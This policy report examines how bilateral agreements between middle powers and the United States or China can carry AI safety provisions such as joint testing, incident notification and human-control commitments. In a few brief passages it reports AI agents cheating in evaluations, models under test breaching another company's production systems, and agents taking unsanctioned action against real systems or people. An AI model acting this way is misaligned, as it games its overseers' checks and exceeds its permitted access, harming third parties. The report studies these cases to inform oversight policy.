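# Bilateral agreements between middle powers and the United States or China as carriers of AI safety provisions

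## The parties, the instruments and the safety provisions at issue

A bilateral agreement is a text in which two governments set out what each will do for the other. Since 2024, a small number of these agreements have included safety provisions, which are terms meant to reduce harm from AI systems, for example by having the two sides test AI models together or leave a certain decision to humans. A safety provision can appear in a binding agreement, which creates obligations under international law, or in a memorandum of understanding, which records what governments intend to do and usually does not bind them. It can also be a single paragraph in a trade agreement or in a deal about chips and data centres.

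The agreements that matter most for frontier AI (models at or near the highest general capability of their time) are between the United States or China and a state that uses AI built in those two countries but does not build equally capable models itself.

### AI superpowers and middle powers

The United States and China are the AI superpowers because most frontier AI comes from companies there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts rise as the research group Epoch AI adds models to the database they are drawn from. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean government count for the same year of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. "Notable"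 is a broader category than "frontier" because Epoch AI includes models for historical significance or high citation rates as well as for performance.

Computing power is even more concentrated, with 90 percent of what frontier AI needs located in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS. China also belongs in the category because of the quality of its models. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

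"Middle power" is an old term with no settled definition. Scholars of international relations have identified middle powers by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how their own diplomats describe them. Writers on AI governance have tended to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, object that a test of economic advancement would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the paper's sample. They instead define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. France and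 Canada are borderline cases because each has a company that trains general-purpose models, Mistral AI and Cohere respectively. Both companies fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations that Schwab and colleagues borrow from a Californian statute.

Other writers use different labels, which carry different expectations. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, writes of "technological swing states", which have enough technical capacity and diplomatic flexibility to mediate between the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, divide states into producers and dependents, and count only the United States and China as producers. For bargaining over a bilateral text, it is enough to define a middle power as a state with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that does not lead in building frontier AI. The UK, Japan, South Korea,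 Canada, Australia, India and the UAE all qualify. South Korea would remain a middle power even if one of its companies crossed a compute threshold next year.

These states must all govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they mapped outside the European Union imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Dependence on foreign models also carries the risk of losing access to them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and public bodies in allied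 countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

### The testing bodies, and who holds the models

On the government side the technical work falls to specialised testing bodies, and two of them matter most for the agreements signed so far.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that the state should test models because developers' own safety research follows no common standard and because tests that bear on national security require knowledge only governments hold. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved it into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre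 of British government, as part of the reorganisation set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of the documents that concern middle powers, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The last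 task is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A middle power that asks CAISI for help with testing might therefore use the results to write rules that CAISI is instructed to resist. CAISI's independence is also uncertain, because its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

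Both bodies work on frontier models that developers lend them by agreement, since neither owns one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already joined, so every major American frontier developer now takes part voluntarily.

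This limits what a promise of access between governments can deliver. Washington can block a transfer, as events in June 2026 showed, because export law reaches the companies, but it has much less power to make a transfer happen. An American official who signs a text on joint testing commits CAISI's staff and know-how, but the models arrive only if the companies agree. NIST's announcement provides for evaluators from across the US government and does not mention foreign ones. Washington's power over the companies may be growing, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that an executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. A foreign partner would have to negotiate separately to benefit from that process, if it could at all.

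Chinese models pose a different difficulty. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights (the numerical parameters that make a model run) of prominent models, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models without asking the company or the Chinese government. But foreign testers still lack access before release, and they do not know what the developer saw during training.

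### What a bilateral text can contain

Pre-release access is permission for a government body to test a model before the public can use it. The United States could promise, for example, that Japanese testers may join CAISI's evaluation of an unreleased American model if the developer consents. Early testing is attractive because it gives the developer a chance to fix faults before anyone exploits them.

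Exchanging test methods and results is a smaller commitment, because no model has to change hands. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, records that in April 2024 the British and American institutes pledged to share evaluation datasets and hold joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. One example of what such cooperation can produce is a joint assessment of July 2026, in which UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, running with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A government without its own laboratory could not have established this itself.

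An incident notification clause obliges each side to tell the other when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under such a clause, Washington would have had to inform its partner through an official channel. Which incidents a clause covers depends on its threshold. The OECD definition that Schwab and colleagues use sets the threshold at death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and harms of similar weight. It excludes near misses, which are a large part of what a testing body would want to hear about.

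Bilateral agreements can also attach safeguards to exported chips and models. The UAE accepted US export conditions, and limits on its cooperation with China, in exchange for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Those terms have little to do with how a model behaves, but a version aimed at safety might require the data centre's operator to keep the developer's misuse monitoring switched on.

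Common standards commit both sides to measure the same things in the same way. The ITU reports that Canada's June 2025 agreement with the UK tied Canada's safety institute and the company Cohere to the testing protocols that the UK and the US had begun to use. The most ambitious form is mutual recognition, under which each side accepts the other's tests or certificates in place of its own.

Commitments to human control reserve a decision for people. In the best-known example, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, will hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons. That agreement involves no middle power, and it is the only one of these examples to which China is a party.

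### Safety provisions and security provisions

A security provision aims to stop theft, diversion or hostile use of chips, models or data. It may also serve safety. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards, so a clause on guarding the weights protects the public as well as the American lead in AI. A ban on re-exporting chips to China may be good policy, but it does not change how the models that run on those chips in Abu Dhabi will fail.

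Governments have made AI safety and AI security harder to tell apart, because London and Washington have both preferred the word "security" since early 2025. When Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Safety in the ordinary sense also covers misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society, as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explained. Yet Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its published research areas largely support his claim. They still include alignment (whether systems behave as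 intended), the control of systems that do not, and AI's influence on people's views.

Lutnick used sharper language in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement that created CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security and promised to hold AI systems to "our national security standards". NIST later dropped "safety" from the title of its AI consortium as well, but one of the consortium's six task groups works on bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

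The title and adjectives of a text are poor evidence of what it requires. It is better to check which harm each clause names and who must do what about it. A paragraph on "secure and trusted AI" may contain only export controls, while a text that never uses the word "safety" may still include a safety provision, such as testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

NIST's description of CAISI gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" on which CAISI will concentrate. The examples do not include loss of control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, although CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. A middle power that cares about loss of control would do well to have the agreement name it, since the word "security" may not cover it.

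### From Bletchley to the technology deals

A government that wants a safety clause in one of the newer American deals has to raise it in talks on supply chains, investment and market access, whereas the AI safety institutes of 2024 negotiated about little besides testing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, around the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, eight AI firms agreed to testing before deployment and the British government announced testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore. The US-UK agreement followed in April 2024, and 16 companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. By the end of that year ten institutes belonged to an international network, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. In early 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign a new international agreement on AI.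 UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* links the refusal to worries that the British government was losing interest in safety. Since September 2025 the United States' preferred instrument has been the Technology Prosperity Deal, a series of non-binding memoranda on science and technology. In December 2025 it added Pax Silica, a grouping on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to models. In September 2026 Brookings counted 24 signatories to Pax Silica and 35 to the AI Opportunity Statement, a wider American text from that June.

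## Deciding whether to seek a bilateral agreement

A government that asks the United States or China for a safety provision has to offer something in return, and it cannot use the same concession again to get tariff relief or military support. It could instead join a coalition of other middle powers, pass laws for its own market, or deal directly with the companies that build the models. The choice depends largely on how much influence a middle power has over an AI superpower, and analysts disagree sharply about that.

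### The dispute over middle-power influence

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues against trying to influence American AI development at all. He thinks rules from abroad work best when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials agree on technical provisions, companies build their compliance systems around them, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. He suggests that the EU's data protection law succeeded in roughly this way. AI now attracts too much attention for that. Governments treat it as a strategic asset, the US administration watches for foreign rules that bind American companies, and Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome more of them. His main example is the EU AI Act, whose enforcement has been repeatedly delayed. A developer that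 finds one of the Act's requirements too burdensome can ask the US government to step in.

Leicht also argues that failed attempts do damage. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety advocates as importers of European policy. A middle-power government that uses scarce leverage to influence how American companies train their models appears at home to put the world's interests ahead of its own citizens', and safety advocates there lose influence on questions where they could help. He would rather see middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and attack, prepare their economies for disruption, and secure a supply of frontier AI. His *Import Imperatives* proposes government-backed framework agreements with the major developers to guard against price rises, reduced access when computing power runs short and, as far as possible, a complete cut-off.

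The AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture start from the same weakness but reach the opposite conclusion. According to the summary of their paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a middle power that can neither win the race to build AI far beyond human abilities nor stop it alone falls back on a "Vassal's Wager": it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty. The wager also assumes that the superpower can control the AI it builds, and the ally cannot influence whether it does. Reliable access to American models would not protect a middle power from a superintelligence that could kill everyone.

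ControlAI and Conjecture therefore propose a binding treaty that can start without either superpower. It would take effect once its signatories represent at least a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a state outside the treaty pursued dangerous AI research, all members would penalise it at the same moment, which would spread any retaliation across the group. The penalties would begin with tighter export controls, then escalate to sanctions and embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members would claim a right of self-defence, on the ground that the research amounts to an armed attack. ControlAI and Conjecture expect each new member to make staying outside more damaging and so draw in others, until one superpower could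 severely weaken the other by joining. They admit that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach.

To meet the treaty's population threshold, India or a large group of other populous states would have to join, because the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have fewer than 800 million people, less than half of what the treaty needs. Leicht says the paper is honest about what coercion would take, but he thinks the plan is impossible to sell because every member would gain so much by defecting. The underlying disagreement is about the risk itself. A government might accept an economic war with the United States to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence if it thinks the threat is likely and near, but if it thinks the threat is unlikely, it would badly damage its economy for little benefit.

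Middle powers have a mixed record of standing together. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to unite against coercion by the strong. Nine months later, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* found more weakness than defiance, and reported doubts in Brazil, India and South Africa about who had appointed Canada to lead. In one clear success, European governments stood by Denmark and prepared trade counter-measures when President Trump threatened to take Greenland, and he settled for an enhanced security pact. Financial markets also reacted badly to the threat, which may have contributed as much as the European response.

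The closest thing to a coalition on AI is the September 2026 declaration "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed at its launch. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, it calls for companies to publish safety protocols backed by mandatory testing, and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. Neither superpower signed, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the UK didn't either. The declaration contains no threats, so it shows that middle powers can agree on what they want, but not whether they would make sacrifices to get it.

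Several writers fall between Leicht and the coalition builders. They want middle powers to bargain and disagree mainly about threats. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the United States needs allied help to beat China and that the allies should demand continued access to frontier AI in return. It argues that this demand is credible only if the allies could instead turn to China and sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, which it acknowledges is currently far outside respectable debate. The essay also warns that Washington might break its promise once it has superintelligence and no longer needs allies, and suggests that they might one day demand kill switches on American data centres.

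Brookings advises middle powers against using their supply positions as pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation they should want to avoid. It expects Washington to answer even a mild collective effort with licence conditions on AI chips, stricter cloud contract terms, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security relationships. Similarly, Leicht told Reed in a June 2026 interview that the United States could retaliate against an allied frontier-model project in unrelated areas, such as intelligence sharing over Ukraine, and that no clever AI policy would solve this.

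Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents a choice among four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing capacity with other states, or hedging by using several suppliers. Bilateral agreements fall under alignment, and Chatham House wants them to specify mutual obligations, guarantees of access, and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), written for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, prefers small groups of states whose industries complement one another, so that no member can easily dominate the rest.

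Much of this dispute is about changing how American companies develop AI, but a bilateral agreement can be limited to joint testing, shared results and incident notification, which mainly give the partner information. Leicht's own resilience programme depends on such information. A health ministry, for example, cannot prepare its hospitals for a model's hacking abilities if it learns of them on the day of release. His objection is therefore weak against a clause that obliges Washington to pass on a warning, though it remains strong against one that would make an American developer retrain a model. His point about attention even favours modest arrangements between testing bodies, which officials can negotiate quietly, over a safety clause in a trade deal that two leaders announce on television.

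### What a middle power can offer or withhold

An asset's value in these talks depends on how much losing it would hurt the superpower, how soon the superpower could replace it, and how much withholding it would hurt the middle power. Writers on leverage tend to overlook the last factor.

Dependence on middle powers is strongest in chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. European and Japanese firms also supply optics, measuring instruments, wafers and chemicals. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. Brookings stresses that these countries depend just as much on American processors, models and cloud services. Japan's planned cluster for robotics models will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all exposed to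 American jurisdiction.

Using a bottleneck as leverage also tends to weaken it. Liu recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Warning of a restriction also gives the target time to stockpile. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained one of its 2024 models on Nvidia chips stockpiled before the American export controls of October 2022. A middle power that threatened to stop selling memory chips could probably use the threat effectively only once.

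Sites and electricity for data centres are easier to find elsewhere. The UAE offered energy, land and money, and gained a privileged place in the American data-centre programme. But Norway and the other Gulf states can also host data centres, and Kazakhstan has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". A host's bargaining position improves somewhat after construction because the building can't be moved, but the host still needs American chips.

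Capital is the easiest to replace. Forethought proposes that governments invest billions or even trillions in leading AI companies, once the companies go public, in exchange for guaranteed access. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, so only a very large investment would be hard to replace. A company's guarantee would also not bind the American government.

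A middle power can also make access to its market depend on safety. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers jointly require testing before deployment and independent audits from any company that wants to sell to them, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Public bodies in the EU alone buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year, but it is less certain how much influence market access gives over the models. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe, which costs little. They also report the opposing argument that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the model itself, so a separate European version would cost more than meeting the code worldwide. This matters for drafting because a documentation requirement will only produce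 paperwork in one market. Requiring a change to the model may affect every user, or it may lead the developer to stay out of the market, leaving the middle power's own firms to compete with worse tools.

Unlike these other assets, testing skill is useful as something to offer but gives a country little to threaten with. In July 2026 UK AISI published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A partner that can produce such findings is worth having. Tran argues more generally that, because nobody can fully explain how these models work, trust has to come from certification, auditing and disclosure, which states such as Singapore, South Korea and India can supply. But if Britain withdrew its testers, CAISI would carry on with its own evaluations. Testing skill therefore gets a country into joint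 work, but probably won't win it a concession that Washington dislikes.

The last asset is the option of going to the other superpower. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined both the American Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation within three weeks. The State Department has since signalled that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they engage substantively in a rival grouping, so the option is worth most before a government uses it.

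The value of these assets will change with the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that it depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models lead cheap or open ones. If progress is fast and the lead is wide, Washington has the means and the motive to ration access, and a place in the supply chain is worth most. If open models nearly match the best, a middle power needs less from Washington. Forethought adds that middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead, which is an argument for seeking an agreement early.

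### The Dutch and Japanese chip-equipment controls of 2023

The effort to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China is the best test of what a country gets from controlling a bottleneck. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Those restrictions would have been much less effective if Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling similar machines there, so Washington pressed both governments to impose their own. Japan's licence requirements for advanced chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September.

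The two governments were then in a strong position, because the American policy could not work without them. Even with their cooperation, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines, an older type, between 2024 and early 2026, and used them to make advanced chips by a slower and more wasteful method. In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that would give the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the US Commerce Department could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China. According to IO+, up to $9 billion of ASML's sales to China are at risk.

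Dutch ministers went to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left his talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

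The bottleneck left the Netherlands heavily exposed. China adds to that exposure, because it is expected to respond to new restrictions by limiting raw materials and now threatens heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. There is some evidence that the bottleneck gave the Dutch influence too. ASML kept selling and servicing older machines in China for years against the wishes of many in Washington, and even the MATCH Act would let allies act through their own law first. The Dutch gained time but did not change what Washington wanted. American companies fared better, as the US government let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Dutch critics complain that their government let itself be pushed around despite holding Europe's strongest geopolitical lever.

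The case is a limited test because neither government is publicly known to have asked for anything on AI safety in return for its controls, so it is unknown whether such a request would have failed. The Dutch experience does suggest that the time to ask for something in return is before agreeing. If the United States wants a Dutch ban on servicing, the Dutch government could ask in the same talks for its testers to join CAISI's evaluations, or for early warning of serious incidents. This would be issue linkage, in which progress on one subject depends on a concession on another. The linkage would also create a risk, since the United States could later withdraw the testing arrangement whenever it was dissatisfied with Dutch export policy.

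### Separate and joint negotiation

Whether suppliers should negotiate separately or together depends on whether the superpower can replace one with another. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose two middle powers sell a superpower similar components. If one stops selling, the superpower buys more from the other and loses 10. If both stop, it has no other supplier and loses 100. Each supplier wants a safety clause under which the superpower would lose 30.

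| Situation | Cost to the superpower of refusing | Response to a clause that costs it 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, one supplier asks alone | 10 | Refuses |
| Substitutes, both ask together | 100 | Can accept |
| Each supplier indispensable, one asks alone | 100 | Can accept |

In separate talks, the superpower refuses each supplier because it would lose 30 by accepting the clause and only 10 by losing that supplier. In joint talks, refusing would mean losing both suppliers, a loss of 100, so it does better to accept. But it could instead offer supplier A a private benefit, such as lower tariffs, to drop the clause and keep selling. Supplier B could then threaten a loss of only 10. The superpower would lose at most 10 plus the tariff relief, so it will prefer this deal to the clause as long as the relief costs it less than 20.

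If A gains as much from the relief as the superpower loses by granting it, A will be tempted to take it unless A values the clause at 20 or more. B can work this out too. Whichever country is left behind can bargain only with a threat worth 10, so each has a reason to settle first. A penalty for leaving the group would weaken this incentive, which is one reason plans for a large coalition need strict rules for their members.

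If each supplier is indispensable, the superpower loses the full 100 if either one withdraws. Either can then obtain the clause alone, and a joint threat adds nothing because the superpower has only 100 to lose. But the two should still tell each other what they plan to ask for. If one asks for a clause that would leave the superpower 30 worse off and the other for one that would leave it 80 worse off, accepting both would leave it 110 worse off, so it would rather lose the supply.

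How much the superpower would lose by accepting a clause matters as much as the strength of the supplier. If it would lose only 5, separate talks can succeed even when the suppliers are substitutes for each other. Incident notification is probably such a clause, while a right to delay the release of an American model would mean a loss for Washington of far more than 30 on this scale. The example also leaves out what the suppliers would lose by halting exports. If A would lose 50 from a halt and the clause is worth 25 to it, the superpower has good reason to doubt the threat. Real suppliers such as ASML and the Korean memory makers would lose a great deal.

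ASML's EUV machines come closest to being indispensable. Data-centre sites and capital are easier to replace, so their owners have the most to gain from negotiating jointly but also the most reason to undercut one another. Leicht has doubts about steering AI development but recommends joint negotiation over access.

### When a bilateral agreement is the better choice

A government should first ask whether it could use what it hopes to get from an agreement. Pre-release access is of little use to a state without people who can test a model, and a warning about a dangerous capability helps only if some agency can act on it. Chatham House therefore advises states that align with a superpower to keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems themselves. A state that lacks such staff might do better to spend its money on them first.

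A bilateral agreement is better than a coalition when the superpower gives up little by accepting the clause, or when the state holds something that nobody else can supply. It also suits work that requires secrecy, because American officials will share unreleased vulnerabilities more readily with one trusted partner than with twenty governments. And it avoids the risk that joining a coalition would conflict with membership in Pax Silica. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would bar Pax Silica members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft does not mention China, and its wording could cover a coalition of middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

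If a clause requires a large concession and the middle power seeking it is a replaceable supplier, a coalition is the better choice, provided its members want the clause enough to turn down side offers. As a middle course, several middle powers can agree privately on a minimum text and each take it into its own talks with Washington. This makes it harder for Washington to play them off against one another, and it avoids creating a bloc that Washington feels obliged to oppose. They could even do this inside an American grouping. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, proposes Pax Silica as an entry point for shared standards on military AI, since the United States depends on partners for the underlying chips and infrastructure.

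Domestic law is preferable when a government wants to control how companies behave in its own market, because it doesn't need another country's consent. Schwab and colleagues argue that states can close many gaps in their rules without waiting for international agreement. Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, which leaves room for legislation. In October 2026 the British government said that it would consider legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents. Such a law could oblige an American developer to report a failure that affects its British customers, but it could not oblige CAISI to share what it found in a classified test. A government has to ask another government for that kind of information, ordinarily through a bilateral agreement. Before signing, it should check that the agreement leaves it free to pass the domestic law as well.

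A direct agreement with a company makes more sense when the company alone controls what the government wants, such as early access to a model or a contact who answers when something goes wrong. It is quicker to negotiate and does not depend on the White House's goodwill. But the US government can stop a company from keeping its word, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic had to cut off its foreign users on US orders. Where that could happen, a bilateral agreement is worth the extra time and effort, and it should commit the US government to allow any testing the company has promised, or at least to give notice before blocking it.

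## Choosing between a treaty, an executive agreement and a memorandum

A promise not to block a company's testing arrangement could be binding under international law, or it could be in a memorandum that the next commerce secretary is free to ignore. Binding and non-binding documents can look alike, and at least one government learned only in court which kind its minister had signed.

### How to tell whether a text binds

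The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains the basic rules for making and ending treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A memorandum can therefore be a treaty if the governments that signed it intended to create legal obligations. China and the UK are parties to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

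Negotiators show whether they intend a text to be legally binding mainly through vocabulary. In a binding text, the "Parties" agree that they "shall" do something, and the text "enters into force". In a non-binding text, the "Participants" "intend to" do it, and the text "comes into effect". Careful drafters of non-binding texts also state that the text creates no legal obligations. The Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea are non-binding, as Cole Donovan, a former State Department official, told FYI, the science-policy news service of the American Institute of Physics.

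The leading case arose from less careful drafting. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their talks about islands and waters that both Bahrain and Qatar claimed. The minutes gave Saudi mediation until May 1991, after which the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. When Qatar went to the court, Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations, and its foreign minister said he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. The court rejected the objection in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). It held that the minutes created rights and obligations because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, and that a minister who had signed such a text could not later say he had intended only a political understanding.

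Titles have misled governments about whether a document is a treaty. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty. In 2025 it found that a "Convention" Gabon relied on against Equatorial Guinea had no force as a treaty.

Even an explicit denial of legal effect may not settle whether an agreement is binding. In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, agreed draft guidance on this question. Its chair explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife 2026) that such a clause is "normally sufficient" to show what the governments intended, but that other provisions may contradict it. For example, a text might deny that it binds anyone but also contain a procedure for settling disputes. Some members wanted a presumption that the denial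 is correct. Others feared that this would let governments write obligations and then disown them.

Fife also pointed out that a non-binding text can still matter legally, for example as evidence of what a treaty means. In 1992, an arbitral tribunal hearing a dispute between the United States and the UK over landing charges at Heathrow used a memorandum to help interpret the two countries' binding air-services agreement.

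A middle power is more likely to make the opposite of Bahrain's mistake and believe that it has a right when it has only a statement of intent. If it wants an obligation, it should use "shall", name who must act and by when, and refuse any clause that says the agreement has no legal effect.

### The American routes

Under the US Constitution, a "treaty" is an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present must approve. Few safety provisions could attract that many votes, and the process can take years. Senate approval also does not reliably prevent a later president from ending a treaty. President Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on a challenge. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals, as it did in 2023 with a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without its approval.

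Most binding American agreements are executive agreements rather than treaties. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which needs only a simple majority in each house and can be passed before or after signature. Trade agreements usually work this way. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), some laws let an agreement take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it within a set time, while others require a new law to approve it. Some technology statutes forbid certain exports until an agreement exists. A president normally ends a congressional-executive agreement by giving the notice its text requires. Lawyers dispute whether he needs Congress's approval to do this, but any statute passed to carry out the agreement stays in force until Congress repeals it.

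The State Department reads its statutory powers broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the department often cites laws that do not expressly authorise international agreements, and generally does not explain how it interprets them. It might similarly cite the laws that give NIST its work on AI as authority for a testing agreement.

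A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress because it relies on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. Courts have said little about how far those powers reach, beyond upholding agreements that settle claims against foreign governments. In practice, presidents use them much more widely, with recent examples including a security agreement with Ukraine and agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information. The latter two are useful precedents for AI, since testers who exchange dangerous findings need the same protection. Any later president can end a sole executive agreement under the agreement's own terms.

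An older treaty can also supply the authority for an executive agreement. The Supreme Court upheld an agreement on criminal jurisdiction over American troops in Japan partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements. But the Senate knew about the planned agreement when it approved the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the Court would otherwise have ruled the same way. Senators voting on the alliance treaties of the 1950s were not considering AI testing, so this argument is unlikely to help Japan, South Korea and Australia much. South Korea has a better foundation in its formal science and technology agreement with the United States, which the two governments extended for ten years in 2023. The United States and Japan extended their own science and technology agreement in July 2024, but for only 18 months.

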